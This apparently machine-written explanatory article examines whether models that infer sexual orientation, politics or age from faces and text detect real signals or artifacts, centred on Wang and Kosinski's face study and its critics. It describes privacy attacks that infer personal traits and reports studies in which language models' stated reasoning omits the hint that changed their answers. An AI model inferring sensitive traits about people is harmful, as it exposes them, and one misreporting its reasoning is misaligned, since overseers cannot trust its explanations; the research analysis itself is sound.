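# Does a model infer a sensitive trait or exploit an artifact? The evidence from faces, text and writing style

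## What does it mean to say that a model infers a sensitive trait?

Attribute inference is the prediction of a personal attribute from data that does not state it. It raises the most concern when the attribute is a sensitive trait, meaning one whose exposure can harm someone, such as sexual orientation, political views, religion or health. Researchers have reported models that predict sexual orientation, politics and personality from a photograph of a face, and others that predict age, location and income from online comments. Many critics accept the models' scores but dispute what produced them. With photographs, a model may be using the shape of the face or the angle of the camera, and with text, it may be using the person's writing style or the topic.

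The best-known case is a study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, which the press reported on in September 2017. They had trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into groups, on photographs of gay and straight users of an American dating site. *Author Note*, their reply to critics, reports that when the classifier was given five photographs each of one gay and one straight person, it correctly identified which was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women.

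### Five explanations that fit the same result

At least five kinds of explanation fit a number like that, and several can hold at once.

The most contentious explanation is a stable bodily difference. Gay and straight people may differ on average in the lasting shape of the face, as distinct from grooming and expression. Kosinski and Wang favour this explanation for part of the effect, and report that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women. In text, the equivalent would be a lasting habit of language, such as a dialect.

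A photograph also records self-presentation, which includes choices such as wearing glasses or make-up, growing a beard, smiling, or holding the camera high or low. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, argue that such choices account for the obvious differences between the dating-site groups. In their survey of 8,000 Americans, gay men and lesbians reported wearing glasses more often than straight people did, and lesbians reported wearing much less eyeshadow than straight women. A model that uses these cues has found something real about the people in the photographs, but the cues reflect customs that change with fashion and differ between countries.

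A model can also predict the trait indirectly, through age, sex or ethnicity, which then act as demographic proxies. In the United States, for example, older people, white people and men are more likely to be conservative, so a program that could only estimate age from a face would still guess politics better than chance. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021), a model was given one liberal and one conservative face from an American dating site and identified which was which 72% of the time. The figure fell to 68% when both people were of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Demography therefore accounted for about 4 of the 22 percentage points above chance, and the other 18 still need an explanation.

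Sometimes the difference is a collection artifact, which comes from how researchers gathered the data and disappears when someone gathers the data another way. Lowe (2015), in *The science of stereotyping*, describes how the psychologist William Cox and his team re-examined earlier experiments in which people guessed sexual orientation from photographs. The gay men and lesbians had higher-quality pictures than the straight people, and once Cox's team controlled for quality, participants could no longer tell the two groups apart. Machine classifiers can also rely on collection artifacts. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a neural network (a program that learns its own rules from examples) that classified face photographs from the *Yale Faces B* collection far better than chance, using only a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the top left corner of each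 image.

Finally, the model may have been trained on the test material. If photographs of one man are in both the training data and the test data, a model can recognise him and repeat his label without having learned anything about gay men in general. A language model can likewise recall facts about a person from its training. Researchers usually prevent overlap by splitting the data by person. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) does this in an experiment on 300 authors from SynthPAI, a collection of synthetic online comments. The attack estimated each author's age from numbers inside a language model, without access to the comments, and was tested only on authors it had not been fitted on. Its average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age, and recognition of known authors cannot explain that improvement.

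### From a photograph to a prediction

Most face studies follow the same few steps, which Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the deep-learning teaching group fast.ai, described in a September 2017 analysis of Wang and Kosinski's preprint. Wang and Kosinski first cropped each photograph to the face. They then used VGG-Face, a neural network that Oxford researchers had trained to recognise individuals, to turn each face into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. Two photographs of the same person tend to give similar embeddings, which is why face recognition works. Finally, they compressed the 4,096 numbers to 500 and fitted a simple regression to them.

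The usual choice for that last step is logistic regression, which Kosinski also used for politics. It gives every number x in the embedding a weight w, and adds up the products:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀x₅₀₀

It then converts the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until people labeled "gay" tend to get a high p and everyone else a low one. The procedure doesn't specify which visual property the weights should reflect. If glasses affect the embedding, and the gay men in the sample wear glasses more often, the weights will reflect glasses.

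The researchers then test the model on data they held out of training. Wang and Kosinski fitted theirs on 90% of the data, tested it on the remaining 10%, and did this ten times. A held-out test shows when a model has merely fitted the quirks of its training examples, but it does not reveal an artifact that runs through the whole collection, because the held-out photographs come from the same website and carry the same artifact.

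None of this takes much skill or money. Howard noted that the technique was the first one in his introductory course and that such a model runs in under 20 seconds on a server that rents for $0.90 an hour.

Language models offer another route, zero-shot prompting, which needs no labelled training set. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, inserted each Reddit user's comments into a fixed prompt and asked the model to guess the writer's age, sex, location, income and other attributes, and to explain its reasoning. In one illustrative comment, the writer complains of getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Melbourne, because drivers there make hook turns. It made the connection from general knowledge absorbed in training, without having its weights fitted to a sample of Melburnians.

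There is no labelled training set to collect badly here, though the test set can still be lopsided. But the researcher did not choose the model's training data and cannot simply hold the test comments out of it. Staab and colleagues checked their comments for memorised text and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. Readers can also check the cue given in the model's stated reasoning, though that cue may not be the one that produced the answer.

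### What a score of 0.91 means

The 91% for gay men is an AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a classifier gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of all people whom the classifier labels correctly. Howard called it "quite misleading" to describe an AUC as accuracy, as the researchers had done. Scientific American's *The Media's Coverage of AI is Bogus* makes the same complaint about a genre of AI news in which a result about pairs leads readers to believe that a model can tell who is gay.

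The task of choosing between two people, knowing that exactly one is gay, arises only in experiments. Someone who wanted to find gay men in a crowd would care about precision, the share of those labelled gay who are gay, and recall, the share of all gay men in the crowd who are found. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, how common the trait is in the population.

Kosinski and Wang work through an example with 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.91. The classifier gives each man a probability of being gay. It gives the gay man the higher probability in about 59,200 of the 65,100 possible pairs of one gay and one straight man (70 × 930). The user has to choose the cutoff for labeling a man gay. In the table below, the counts of gay men come from Kosinski and Wang, and the other columns are calculated.

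| Men labelled gay | Actually gay | Expected by random draw | Precision | Recall | Accuracy over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 7 | 47% | 67% | 92.4% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 2.1 | 77% | 33% | 94.6% |
| Top 10 | 9 | 0.7 | 90% | 13% | 93.8% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | none | 0% | 93.0% |

So 53 of the 100 men with the highest scores are straight. Even a perfect classifier would have 30 straight men in its top 100, because there are only 70 gay men in total. A stricter cut-off mislabels fewer straight men as gay but misses more gay men. If the classifier labels only the 10 highest-scoring men as gay, it is right about nine of them and misses the other 61 gay men.

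A popular objection comes from the bottom row. A rule that calls every man straight is correct for 930 of the 1,000, so its accuracy is 93%. That is higher than 91%, and higher than the classifier's accuracy when the user labels the top 100 as gay. But the rule is useless because it identifies no gay men. It gives every man the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. In answering the objection, Kosinski and Wang concede that their best model "had an accuracy of 91%" and compare that with the 93%, which again confuses AUC with accuracy. They are still right that accuracy is a poor guide to what a classifier can do when one group is rare.

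A cue that works well in a balanced sample can also be much less precise in a population where the trait is rare. Lowe quotes an invented case from Cox, in which every gay man wears a pink shirt and so do 10% of straight men. As a classifier, the shirt has an AUC of 0.95. In a sample that is half gay and half straight, 91% of the men in pink would be gay. In a population where 5% of men are gay, only about a third would be. Wang and Kosinski's sample had equal numbers of gay and straight people, so precision in that sample would be a poor guide to precision among people on a street or in a company.

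### Three claims that need separate evidence

Reports of these results tend to conflate three claims: that a model can tell two sets of data apart, that it can predict the trait for new people in new settings, and that the trait has a biological or other stable cause that shows in the face.

Neural networks can easily tell two datasets apart, often by trivial differences. Liu and He's *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) showed that even very small networks can identify which large image collection a picture came from. Saleknia and Sabokrou's *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) traced much of this ability to picture size. Their networks sorted images from three web collections with 84–87% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The same networks reached 88–89% when trained only on the small distortions that resizing leaves in each image. These were general web pictures, not portraits,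 but any two groups of portraits with different typical sizes could differ in the same way.

In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) prompted image models from Google and OpenAI to make AI-generated faces look "gay" or "straight", then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. The classifiers were right 83–88% of the time, but close to 50% when both groups of faces were made with the same instruction. The people pictured don't exist and have no sexual orientation, so what the classifiers had learned was how the two image models depict sexual orientation.

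Wang and Kosinski used photographs of real people, and Howard concluded that their evidence showed only that, in some situations, a neural network can distinguish some photographs of gay dating-site users from some photographs of straight ones. He considered the slogan that AI cannot tell if you are gay as unsupported as its opposite, and "irresponsible". He thought it was unknown whether the model would work elsewhere. By his description, the preprint's only outside test compared Facebook photographs of conspicuously gay users with dating-site photographs of straight users. A model could do well on that test partly by distinguishing Facebook photographs from dating-site photographs.

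For politics, there is better evidence that prediction works in new settings. The model that Kosinski trained on American dating-site users reached 71% accuracy on American Facebook users, 68% on Canadian dating-site users and 67% on British ones. An artifact peculiar to one website would not make predictions accurate on another, but differences in self-presentation easily could. Kosinski writes that the result does not necessarily mean that liberals and conservatives have innately different faces, and that better measurements of expression, head pose and similar temporary features might explain all of it.

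The claim about cause is the hardest to support, and classification scores provide little evidence for it. Wang and Kosinski argued that VGG-Face captures lasting facial features because its makers trained it to recognise people. Howard answered with a test by Tom White of Victoria University, in which the same network's output separated happy faces from neutral ones with an AUC of 0.92, even though a smile is temporary. Wang and Kosinski also took their results as support for the prenatal hormone theory, which traces same-sex attraction to unusual hormone exposure before birth. Calling Bullshit's *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study from a university course on bad quantitative arguments, accepts all the raw results but lists seven other ways face shape and orientation could be linked, from shared genes to diet and exercise. It adds that the test was unlikely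 to count against the theory, since its supporters could have explained away a finding of no difference.

In *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) find the same step in a study of personality, whose researchers treated their model's accuracy as evidence that faces and personality share a cause. Kosinski and Wang have since written that they did not design or intend their study to explore the hormone theory, but they cite the theory's agreement with their findings as perhaps the most important reason to believe that the classifier responds to faces. That reasoning works only if the theory is already well established, and the sociologist Greggor Mattson, whom Howard quotes, denies that it is even widely accepted.

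## Which tests can tell a real signal from an artifact?

A high score on held-out photographs fits all of these explanations, from hormones to camera angle. To choose between them, researchers need tests where the explanations predict different results.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of why the usual test cannot tell a real signal from an artifact. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. It had learned to use location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were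 smaller. If the test pictures have the same layout as the training pictures, the score cannot show which of the three rules (shape, size or location) the network uses.

Geirhos and colleagues call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on data from the same source as the training data but fails on other data. They list earlier names for the idea, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They advise researchers not to credit a network with an ability when a shortcut would explain the score. Much work on finding and correcting shortcuts has followed, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets still often share the misleading correlations of the training data.

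### A worked example: the camera angle

Suppose 60% of group A's portraits and 40% of group B's show the face from below. A rule that uses only the angle scores those photographs 1 and all others 0. If we pair a random person from A with a random person from B, the rule correctly gives the member of A the higher score in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), gives the member of B the higher score in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), and ties in the other 48%. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. Among photographs taken at the same angle, every pair ties and the AUC falls to 0.50.

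Suppose there is also a weak real signal: 55% of group A and 45% of group B have attached earlobes, whatever the angle of the photograph. A model that weights both cues correctly does slightly better than the angle rule and keeps some of its accuracy when the angle is held constant.

| What the model uses | AUC, all photographs | AUC, same angle only |
|---|---|---|
| Angle | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Earlobes | 0.55 | 0.55 |
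| Both | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The full model beats the angle rule by only 0.02, although earlobes alone score 0.05 above chance. Subtracting the angle rule's score from the full model's would therefore understate what the face contributes. The within-angle comparison gives the right answer here only because the example has a single, known confound.

### Can something other than the face reproduce the score?

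The simplest test is a confound-only baseline. The researcher trains a second model on only the suspected confound and compares its score with the original model's. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used this test to check whether a model that diagnosed autism from brain scans was picking up head movement. A baseline score near 0.50 means that the confound, at least as the researcher measured it, does not explain the result by itself. A baseline score equal to the original model's shows that the confound is enough to produce that score, but not that the original model used it, since a different cue could produce the same score.

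One useful test combines the baseline with the model's predictions. *Radiomics side experiments and DAFIT approach in identifying pulmonary hypertension*, a study of heart scans, predicted the diagnosis with three kinds of regression: one used a confound such as age or body mass index, one used the model's predictions, and one used both. If the regression with both explains more than the one with only the confound, the model has found something besides that confound.

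Another method uses the original photographs throughout. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) proposes shuffling the labels among people who share the same value of the confound, then retraining the model. In the portrait set, a researcher would shuffle the A and B labels among the photographs taken from below, and separately among the rest. The 60–40 split stays the same, but any link between earlobes and group disappears. If the retrained model still scores about 0.60, the angle alone is enough to produce that score. Spisak (2021), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling*, offers two related significance tests. One tests the assumption that the confound does not influence the predictions, and the other tests the assumption that it drives them entirely. The tests can reject both assumptions,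 as they would for a model that used both the angle and the earlobes.

All of these methods require someone to suspect the confound and record it. Few people would have thought to record the traces of resizing that Saleknia and Sabokrou found in web images.

A negative control can reveal an artifact that nobody has identified. The researcher removes the claimed signal from the input and checks whether the method still works. If the claim is about faces, a model trained on the background alone should score 0.50 if there is no artifact. The corner patch from *Yale Faces B* was such a control, and the network's success on it showed that the collection contained an artifact. But a network trained on whole photographs may still have used the faces and ignored the corners.

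The main difficulty is removing the signal completely without removing anything else. Blurring, which one replication of the sexual orientation study used, hides fine detail but leaves skin tone, brightness and often a beard or glasses. Keeping only the outline of the face discards make-up and background and preserves shape, but a low camera or a smile also changes the outline of the jaw. The researcher should also retrain the model on the altered pictures, since a network trained only on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones simply because they are unfamiliar. For text, a comparable check measures how much two documents overlap in content, which captures topic but not style.

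### Matching and statistical adjustment

Matching compares only people who share the same value of the confound. With 1,000 photographs per group, a researcher could keep 400 taken from below and 400 taken from other angles in each group, and discard the rest. The camera angle then carries no information about the group, so any AUC reliably above 0.50 must come from something other than the angle.

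Matching works only if the researcher recorded the angles correctly. Suppose one in five were recorded wrong, at random. Within each recorded angle, group A would still have more photographs actually taken from below, and a model that detects the true angle would score about 0.56. That is more than the earlobes contribute, and it would look like a real signal that had survived matching.

Statistical adjustment keeps all the photographs. In the usual method, confound regression, the researcher estimates how much of each input number the confound predicts, subtracts that part, and trains the model on the remainder. Chyzhyk and colleagues show in simulations that making this estimate on the training and test data together leads to wrong conclusions, so the researcher has to make it on the training data alone.

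Even a properly separated adjustment can add the information it was meant to remove. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this with a model that used bank records to predict which customers would open a term deposit. They chose the answer itself as the confound to remove, the most extreme choice possible. This should have made prediction harder, but the AUC of a decision tree (a model made of yes-or-no splits) rose from 0.75 to 0.98. When they shuffled the inputs, which destroyed any real information, the adjustment raised the AUC from 0.48 to 0.99. The subtraction had left tiny differences between the numbers for the two kinds of customer, and the tree could split on them. Several other nonlinear models had the same problem, but logistic regression did not.

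Ordinary confounds can apparently leak in this way too. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, researchers predicted scores on a cognitive test from features of people's speech. The predictions improved slightly after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, and they concluded that information about those three had leaked in. Predictions that improve after adjustment are therefore a warning sign. Repeating the adjustment on shuffled inputs often exposes the leak, although Hamdan and colleagues found a case that this check misses.

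As an alternative to confound regression, Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest leaving the training data alone and choosing test sets in which the trait and the confound are unrelated. The two methods can give conflicting results. In one dataset, the researchers predicted income from social background and mental health, and tested how much of the prediction came from educational qualifications. Confound regression implied that qualifications played no part. On the chosen test sets, the predictions were no better than chance overall, which implied that qualifications explained almost everything. The researchers think that both kinds of information probably contribute and are hard to separate. A face study that reports a single adjusted score could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

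### New photographs and new people

Researchers can avoid many artifacts by standardising the photographs. They use the same camera, distance, angle and lighting for everyone, and ask for a neutral expression and no glasses or make-up. If a model still separates the groups, it is not using anything the protocol fixed, but it may be using plucked eyebrows, a tan, body weight or a difference in who volunteered.

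A failure under these conditions is harder to interpret, because standardised collections tend to be small. With 50 people in each group, a classifier that guesses will usually score an AUC between 0.39 and 0.61. A true AUC of 0.55 would be hard to tell from guessing, and a researcher would need several hundred people per group to detect it reliably.

A transfer test applies a trained model to data from a different source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospitals, for example by a metal token in the scans, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. Success on a new source, as with Kosinski's model of politics, rules out artifacts peculiar to the old source but not a habit that both sources share. If members of group A hold the camera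 low on every dating site, the angle rule will score 0.60 on each site.

A model may fail to transfer for several reasons, including poorer photographs, a different population or a custom that has not spread. An AUC well below 0.50 is more informative than one near it, because few causes other than a reversed custom would produce it. For example, the angle rule would score 0.40 on a site where group B held the camera low instead.

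How researchers split a dataset also matters. Wang and Kosinski had about five photographs per person. If a researcher randomly assigned 90% of the photographs to training and the rest to testing, a person with five photographs, one of them in the test set, would have a 99.99% chance of having at least one of the other four in the training set. Splitting by person, so that all of someone's photographs go into the same set, prevents this. Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend splitting the same way by any other categorical variable, such as hospital or website. None of these splits can remove overlap between the dataset and the data on which someone else trained the underlying network.

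### Changing one thing at a time

A counterfactual control gives the most direct evidence of which cue a model uses. It compares two inputs that differ only in the factor under test. Researchers could photograph the same person from below and from eye level, and see whether the predicted group changes. They could also replace "hook turn" with "left turn" in the Melbourne comment and ask GPT-4 again.

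Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for language models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. It made the error in 26 of 30 answers when the two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were renamed "a" and "b" and nothing else changed, so the original names were causing the error.

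Edits like this can still mislead the researcher. Some change several things at once, and some behaviours, such as whether a model names a story's heroine Sarah or Anna, shift with any rewording. Karvonen and colleagues filter out both kinds. Comparing the edit with a second, neutral one also helps. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six language models to match three short texts to their authors' ages and sexes. The most accurate model did significantly worse when the prompt said that the texts came from a community-college biology final, but not when it called them a written survey. The drop therefore came from the mention of the college rather than from the addition of a line to the prompt.

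A counterfactual test shows which cues change a model's prediction, but not how much each cue contributes to its overall performance. Adding glasses to a face might change the prediction sharply, but if hardly anyone in the dataset wears glasses, they cannot account for much of the AUC. The test also does not show whether the cue is related to the trait outside the dataset.

### Labels, plans and shared data

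A test's labels should not come from the input that the model sees. If annotators guess a writer's age by reading the text, a model can match their guesses by relying on the same stereotypes. Lee's three texts were handwritten exam answers on happiness by students aged 17, 28 and 45, whose ages Lee had on record. The 17-year-old wrote in a formal, cautious style. With no information about the source, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made 94% of its assignments correctly, while three other models did about as well as guessing. One of those, DeepSeek V4, attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90% of the time. If the labels had come from readers who also associate formality with age, DeepSeek V4 might well have looked accurate. Lee chose only three texts, which run against the stereotype, so the result shows that the error happens but not how common it is.

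Independent labels can be wrong too. The preference given in a dating profile does not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph, but a gay man who conceals his orientation will appear in the data as straight. Such errors usually weaken a real association. Labels cause a more serious problem when they determine where the data come from, for instance if all the gay men's photographs are from one website and all the straight men's from another.

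Preregistration prevents researchers from trying twenty combinations of cropping, filtering and classifier and reporting only the best one. Before seeing the results, they publish their hypothesis, their rules for excluding data and their planned analysis. But if the dataset is flawed, the results of a preregistered study will still reflect the flaw.

Reanalysis can find such flaws if outsiders have the data. Other researchers could try the corner patch because *Yale Faces B* was available to them. Howard had no access to Wang and Kosinski's photographs or code, so he could not confirm that their analysis was correct. But releasing data on sensitive traits is risky, since a public file of faces labelled by sexual orientation would expose the people in it. Sharing the embeddings instead would not fully protect them, because face embeddings are designed to identify people. Controlled access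 for independent researchers seems a more sensible compromise.

### When a control removes too much

Camera angle, treated so far as a nuisance, can also be a consequence of belonging to a group. Members of group A might hold the camera low because people in their circle pose that way. Comparing only photographs taken from the same angle would then remove part of the real association between the group and its pictures, which is called over-control. Similarly, if older people write more about grandchildren, a model that ignores topic will miss some of the evidence of age in their comments.

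Chyzhyk and colleagues argue that what counts as a confound depends on the research question, not the data. Patients with many diseases move more in a brain scanner than healthy people do. They will also move more in the clinic where doctors would use the model, so it makes little sense to force the model to ignore movement. But if one hospital recruited most of the patients, the model may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner, which will be useless elsewhere. In a face study, grooming is comparable to movement, and the website the photos came from is comparable to the scanner.

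The right control therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model can tell two sets of photographs apart, a held-out test is enough, whichever cues the model uses. If the claim is that it can predict the trait for new people in new settings, researchers should remove collection artifacts but leave self-presentation alone, and transfer tests are the most relevant evidence. In the portrait example, the relevant figure would then be 0.62, as long as the habit of holding the camera low carries over to the new setting. A claim about facial morphology also requires controlling for grooming, expression and angle, so the relevant figure is 0.55, and even that would not establish a biological cause.

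Some adjustments can create an association that did not exist. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of patients admitted to hospital for either of two diseases. Among those patients, people with one disease are less likely to have the other, although neither protects against the other. Statisticians call this collider bias. A face study could introduce it by matching people on how many replies their dating profiles receive. If facial features and orientation both affect the number of replies, the two may be related among people with equal numbers of replies even if they are unrelated in general.

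### Heat maps and stated reasons

Many studies try to avoid this work by examining which parts of the input influence the model's prediction. For images, the usual tool is a saliency map, which colours each part of a picture by its estimated influence. Wang and Kosinski covered parts of the face in turn and mapped how much the prediction changed. Howard objected that such a map does not show how much more important the red areas are than the blue ones, or why they matter. A red patch over the nose could result from the shape of the nose, make-up or the camera angle.

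Some saliency maps barely depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In a second check, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Simple gradient maps and the popular method Grad-CAM passed, but two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed when the weights became random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a picture without using the network.

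A map can pass these checks and still be poor at finding artifacts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on a planted hospital tag, striped pattern or blurred background. Maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who already suspected them, but were much less useful for the blur. They also sometimes suggested that a sound network depended on a planted cue. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told what to look for. This is a serious limitation for face studies, where the artifact may be a difference in picture quality, as in the experiments that Cox re-examined.

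Recent results are mixed on whether Grad-CAM maps reveal an artifact. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network trained to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of a car. The hottest point of the map fell on the corner in every picture with the square, and in 92% of pictures without it. But in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that had learned to identify sheep by a coloured patch mistook an unmarked sheep for a cow, and the Grad-CAM map did not reveal the patch. Tracing the error back to the training pictures did.

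The choice of explanation method also matters. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from older convolutional networks, such as VGG-Face, do not reliably carry over to newer vision transformers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found that the ranking can change even for one network and one set of breast scans, depending on how the researcher hides the highlighted regions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) takes a more promising approach, which provides a measurement instead of relying on a few striking pictures. It averages the maps over a whole dataset and compares the model under test with two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute.

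Language models can explain their guesses in words, which is more convenient but not much more reliable. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In one experiment, researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct answer always had the same letter. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often chose that letter on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

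Other models do better, though unevenly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with public weights and counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of explanations that disclosed the hint's influence ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Disclosure also depends on which text a reader can see. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of such cases mentioned the hint in the preliminary reasoning but not in the answer, and 11.8% mentioned it in neither.

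*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete rather than false. That is a fair point about the models, but an incomplete explanation can still hide an artifact. If a model's explanation mentions the hook turn but not a username that contains "Melb", it leaves out the cue that critics would want to know about.

Explanations after the fact are no better. When Lee revealed the writers' true ages, DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations of its choices, yet with no information about the source it had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models. Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a second model three tools for doing so and asked it to predict which edits to a prompt would change the first model's behaviour. The second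 model did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. A stated reason is still a useful hypothesis, because anyone with access to the model can test it by deleting the cited cue and running the prompt again.

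## What did the 2018 study of sexual orientation from faces find, and what did its critics show?

Wang and Kosinski published their study in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018 and claimed in its title that neural networks are better than people at telling sexual orientation from a face. Later studies broadly reproduced the scores. Critics mostly argued about what produced them, and Kosinski and Wang responded in their *Author Note*, which they were still revising in March 2022.

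### From dating profiles to 35,326 photographs

The researchers began with public profiles from an American dating site. They downloaded about five photographs each of some 70,000 people, according to Howard's *Can Neural Nets Detect Sexual Orientation?* (2017). They used a commercial program called Face++ to locate the faces, and discarded photographs with several people or with faces that were hidden or turned away from the camera. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small tasks, then screened out anyone who did not look like a white adult. This left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, half of them gay.

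The researchers then fitted logistic regressions to the compressed VGG-Face embeddings, one for men and one for women. They held out a twentieth of the data, fitted the model on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every part. (Howard's account of the preprint has ten rounds rather than 20.)

The study labeled users by the sex of the partners they were looking for, because the site did not list sexual orientation. *Your lallies look like darts, and you've got nanti carts* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, objects that activity and identity overlap but are not the same. Kosinski and Wang reply to a slightly different complaint, that users may have lied. They think that people seeking partners have little reason to lie, and that correcting any wrong labels would probably raise the scores. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but it does not answer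 the objection about what the labels mean. The study compared people who sought only men with people who sought only women and left out bisexual people, as Kosinski and Wang acknowledge.

Other critics pointed out that everyone in the sample was white. Howard guessed that the researchers did this to make training easier. Kosinski and Wang say they tried to find a more diverse sample and could not. They expect similar results for other ethnic groups because similar biological, developmental and cultural factors affect those groups, but the study has no data to test this.

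### The scores

The table gives the main results as AUCs, so each figure is the share of gay–straight pairs that the method ranked correctly.

| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 61% | 54% |
| VGG-Face, one photograph | 81% | 71% |
| VGG-Face, five photographs | 91% | 83% |
| Position of facial features only, five photographs | 85% | 70% |
| Outline of the face only | 75% | 63% |
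| Model trained only to tell men from women | 57% | 58% |

The press mostly reported the 91%, but only 219 of the nearly 4,000 gay men in the sample had the five usable photographs that figure required. The estimate is still fairly precise, since with a similar number of straight men the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. The greater worry is that men who post five clear, front-facing pictures of themselves may differ from other men. The 81% comes from the whole male sample, so it is the better guide to how well the method works on an ordinary profile.

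The classifier did better with five photographs of a person than with one. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, describes combining several photographs by converting each predicted probability to log-odds, taking the average, and converting it back to a probability. Averaging reduces the influence of anything that varies between pictures, such as a shadow or a passing expression, so the improvement implies that the classifier responds to something that tends to stay the same for each person.

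Averaging five photographs of a person could strengthen a signal from camera angle as well as one from bone structure, because many habits stay the same across photographs, as the shape of the face does. Soranzo and Bruno (2020), in *Nonverbal communication in selfies posted on Instagram*, classified ten selfies from each of 200 people by whether the camera was below, level with or above the face. About 65% of the people used the same position in at least six of their ten selfies, compared with the roughly 40% expected if everyone had chosen a position afresh each time.

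### The authors' own checks

Wang and Kosinski anticipated the objection that their classifier used something other than the face, and they ran several checks.

Kosinski and Wang made heat maps by covering parts of the photographs, and these showed that the face mattered and the background did not. They cite the maps in reply to critics who suspect the background. Together with the tight cropping, the maps are fairly good evidence against that suspicion, but not evidence of which property of the face mattered.

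The *Author Note* also repeats the argument that VGG-Face concentrates on lasting features. Tom White's earlier test with happy and neutral faces was evidence against this, and Wang and Kosinski's own abstract lists grooming style among the features their classifier used.

A better check on face shape used the positions of points on the face instead of pixels. Face++ marks 83 of these points, including 19 along the outline, 20 around the eyes and 10 on the nose. The researchers measured the distance between every pair of points within each feature, divided it by the distance between the eyes, and fitted a new regression to the results. As the table shows, this model did almost as well as VGG-Face for men, although it had no direct information about skin tone, eyeshadow or glasses. A model using only the outline scored 75% for men, and the researchers argued that people cannot easily change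 their outline. However, Leuner notes that these measurements may be sensitive to head angle and smiling. The check therefore shows that make-up and glasses are not needed for a high score, but it does not show that the faces themselves differ in shape.

The paper's title comes from its comparison with human judges. Howard objected that the comparison was unfair because the regression had learned from thousands of labelled faces and the judges had seen none. In a fairer test, the judges would first study many labelled examples, as the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy had done when comparing people with a neural network on other images. Without that step, the result does not support the paper's opening claim that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive.

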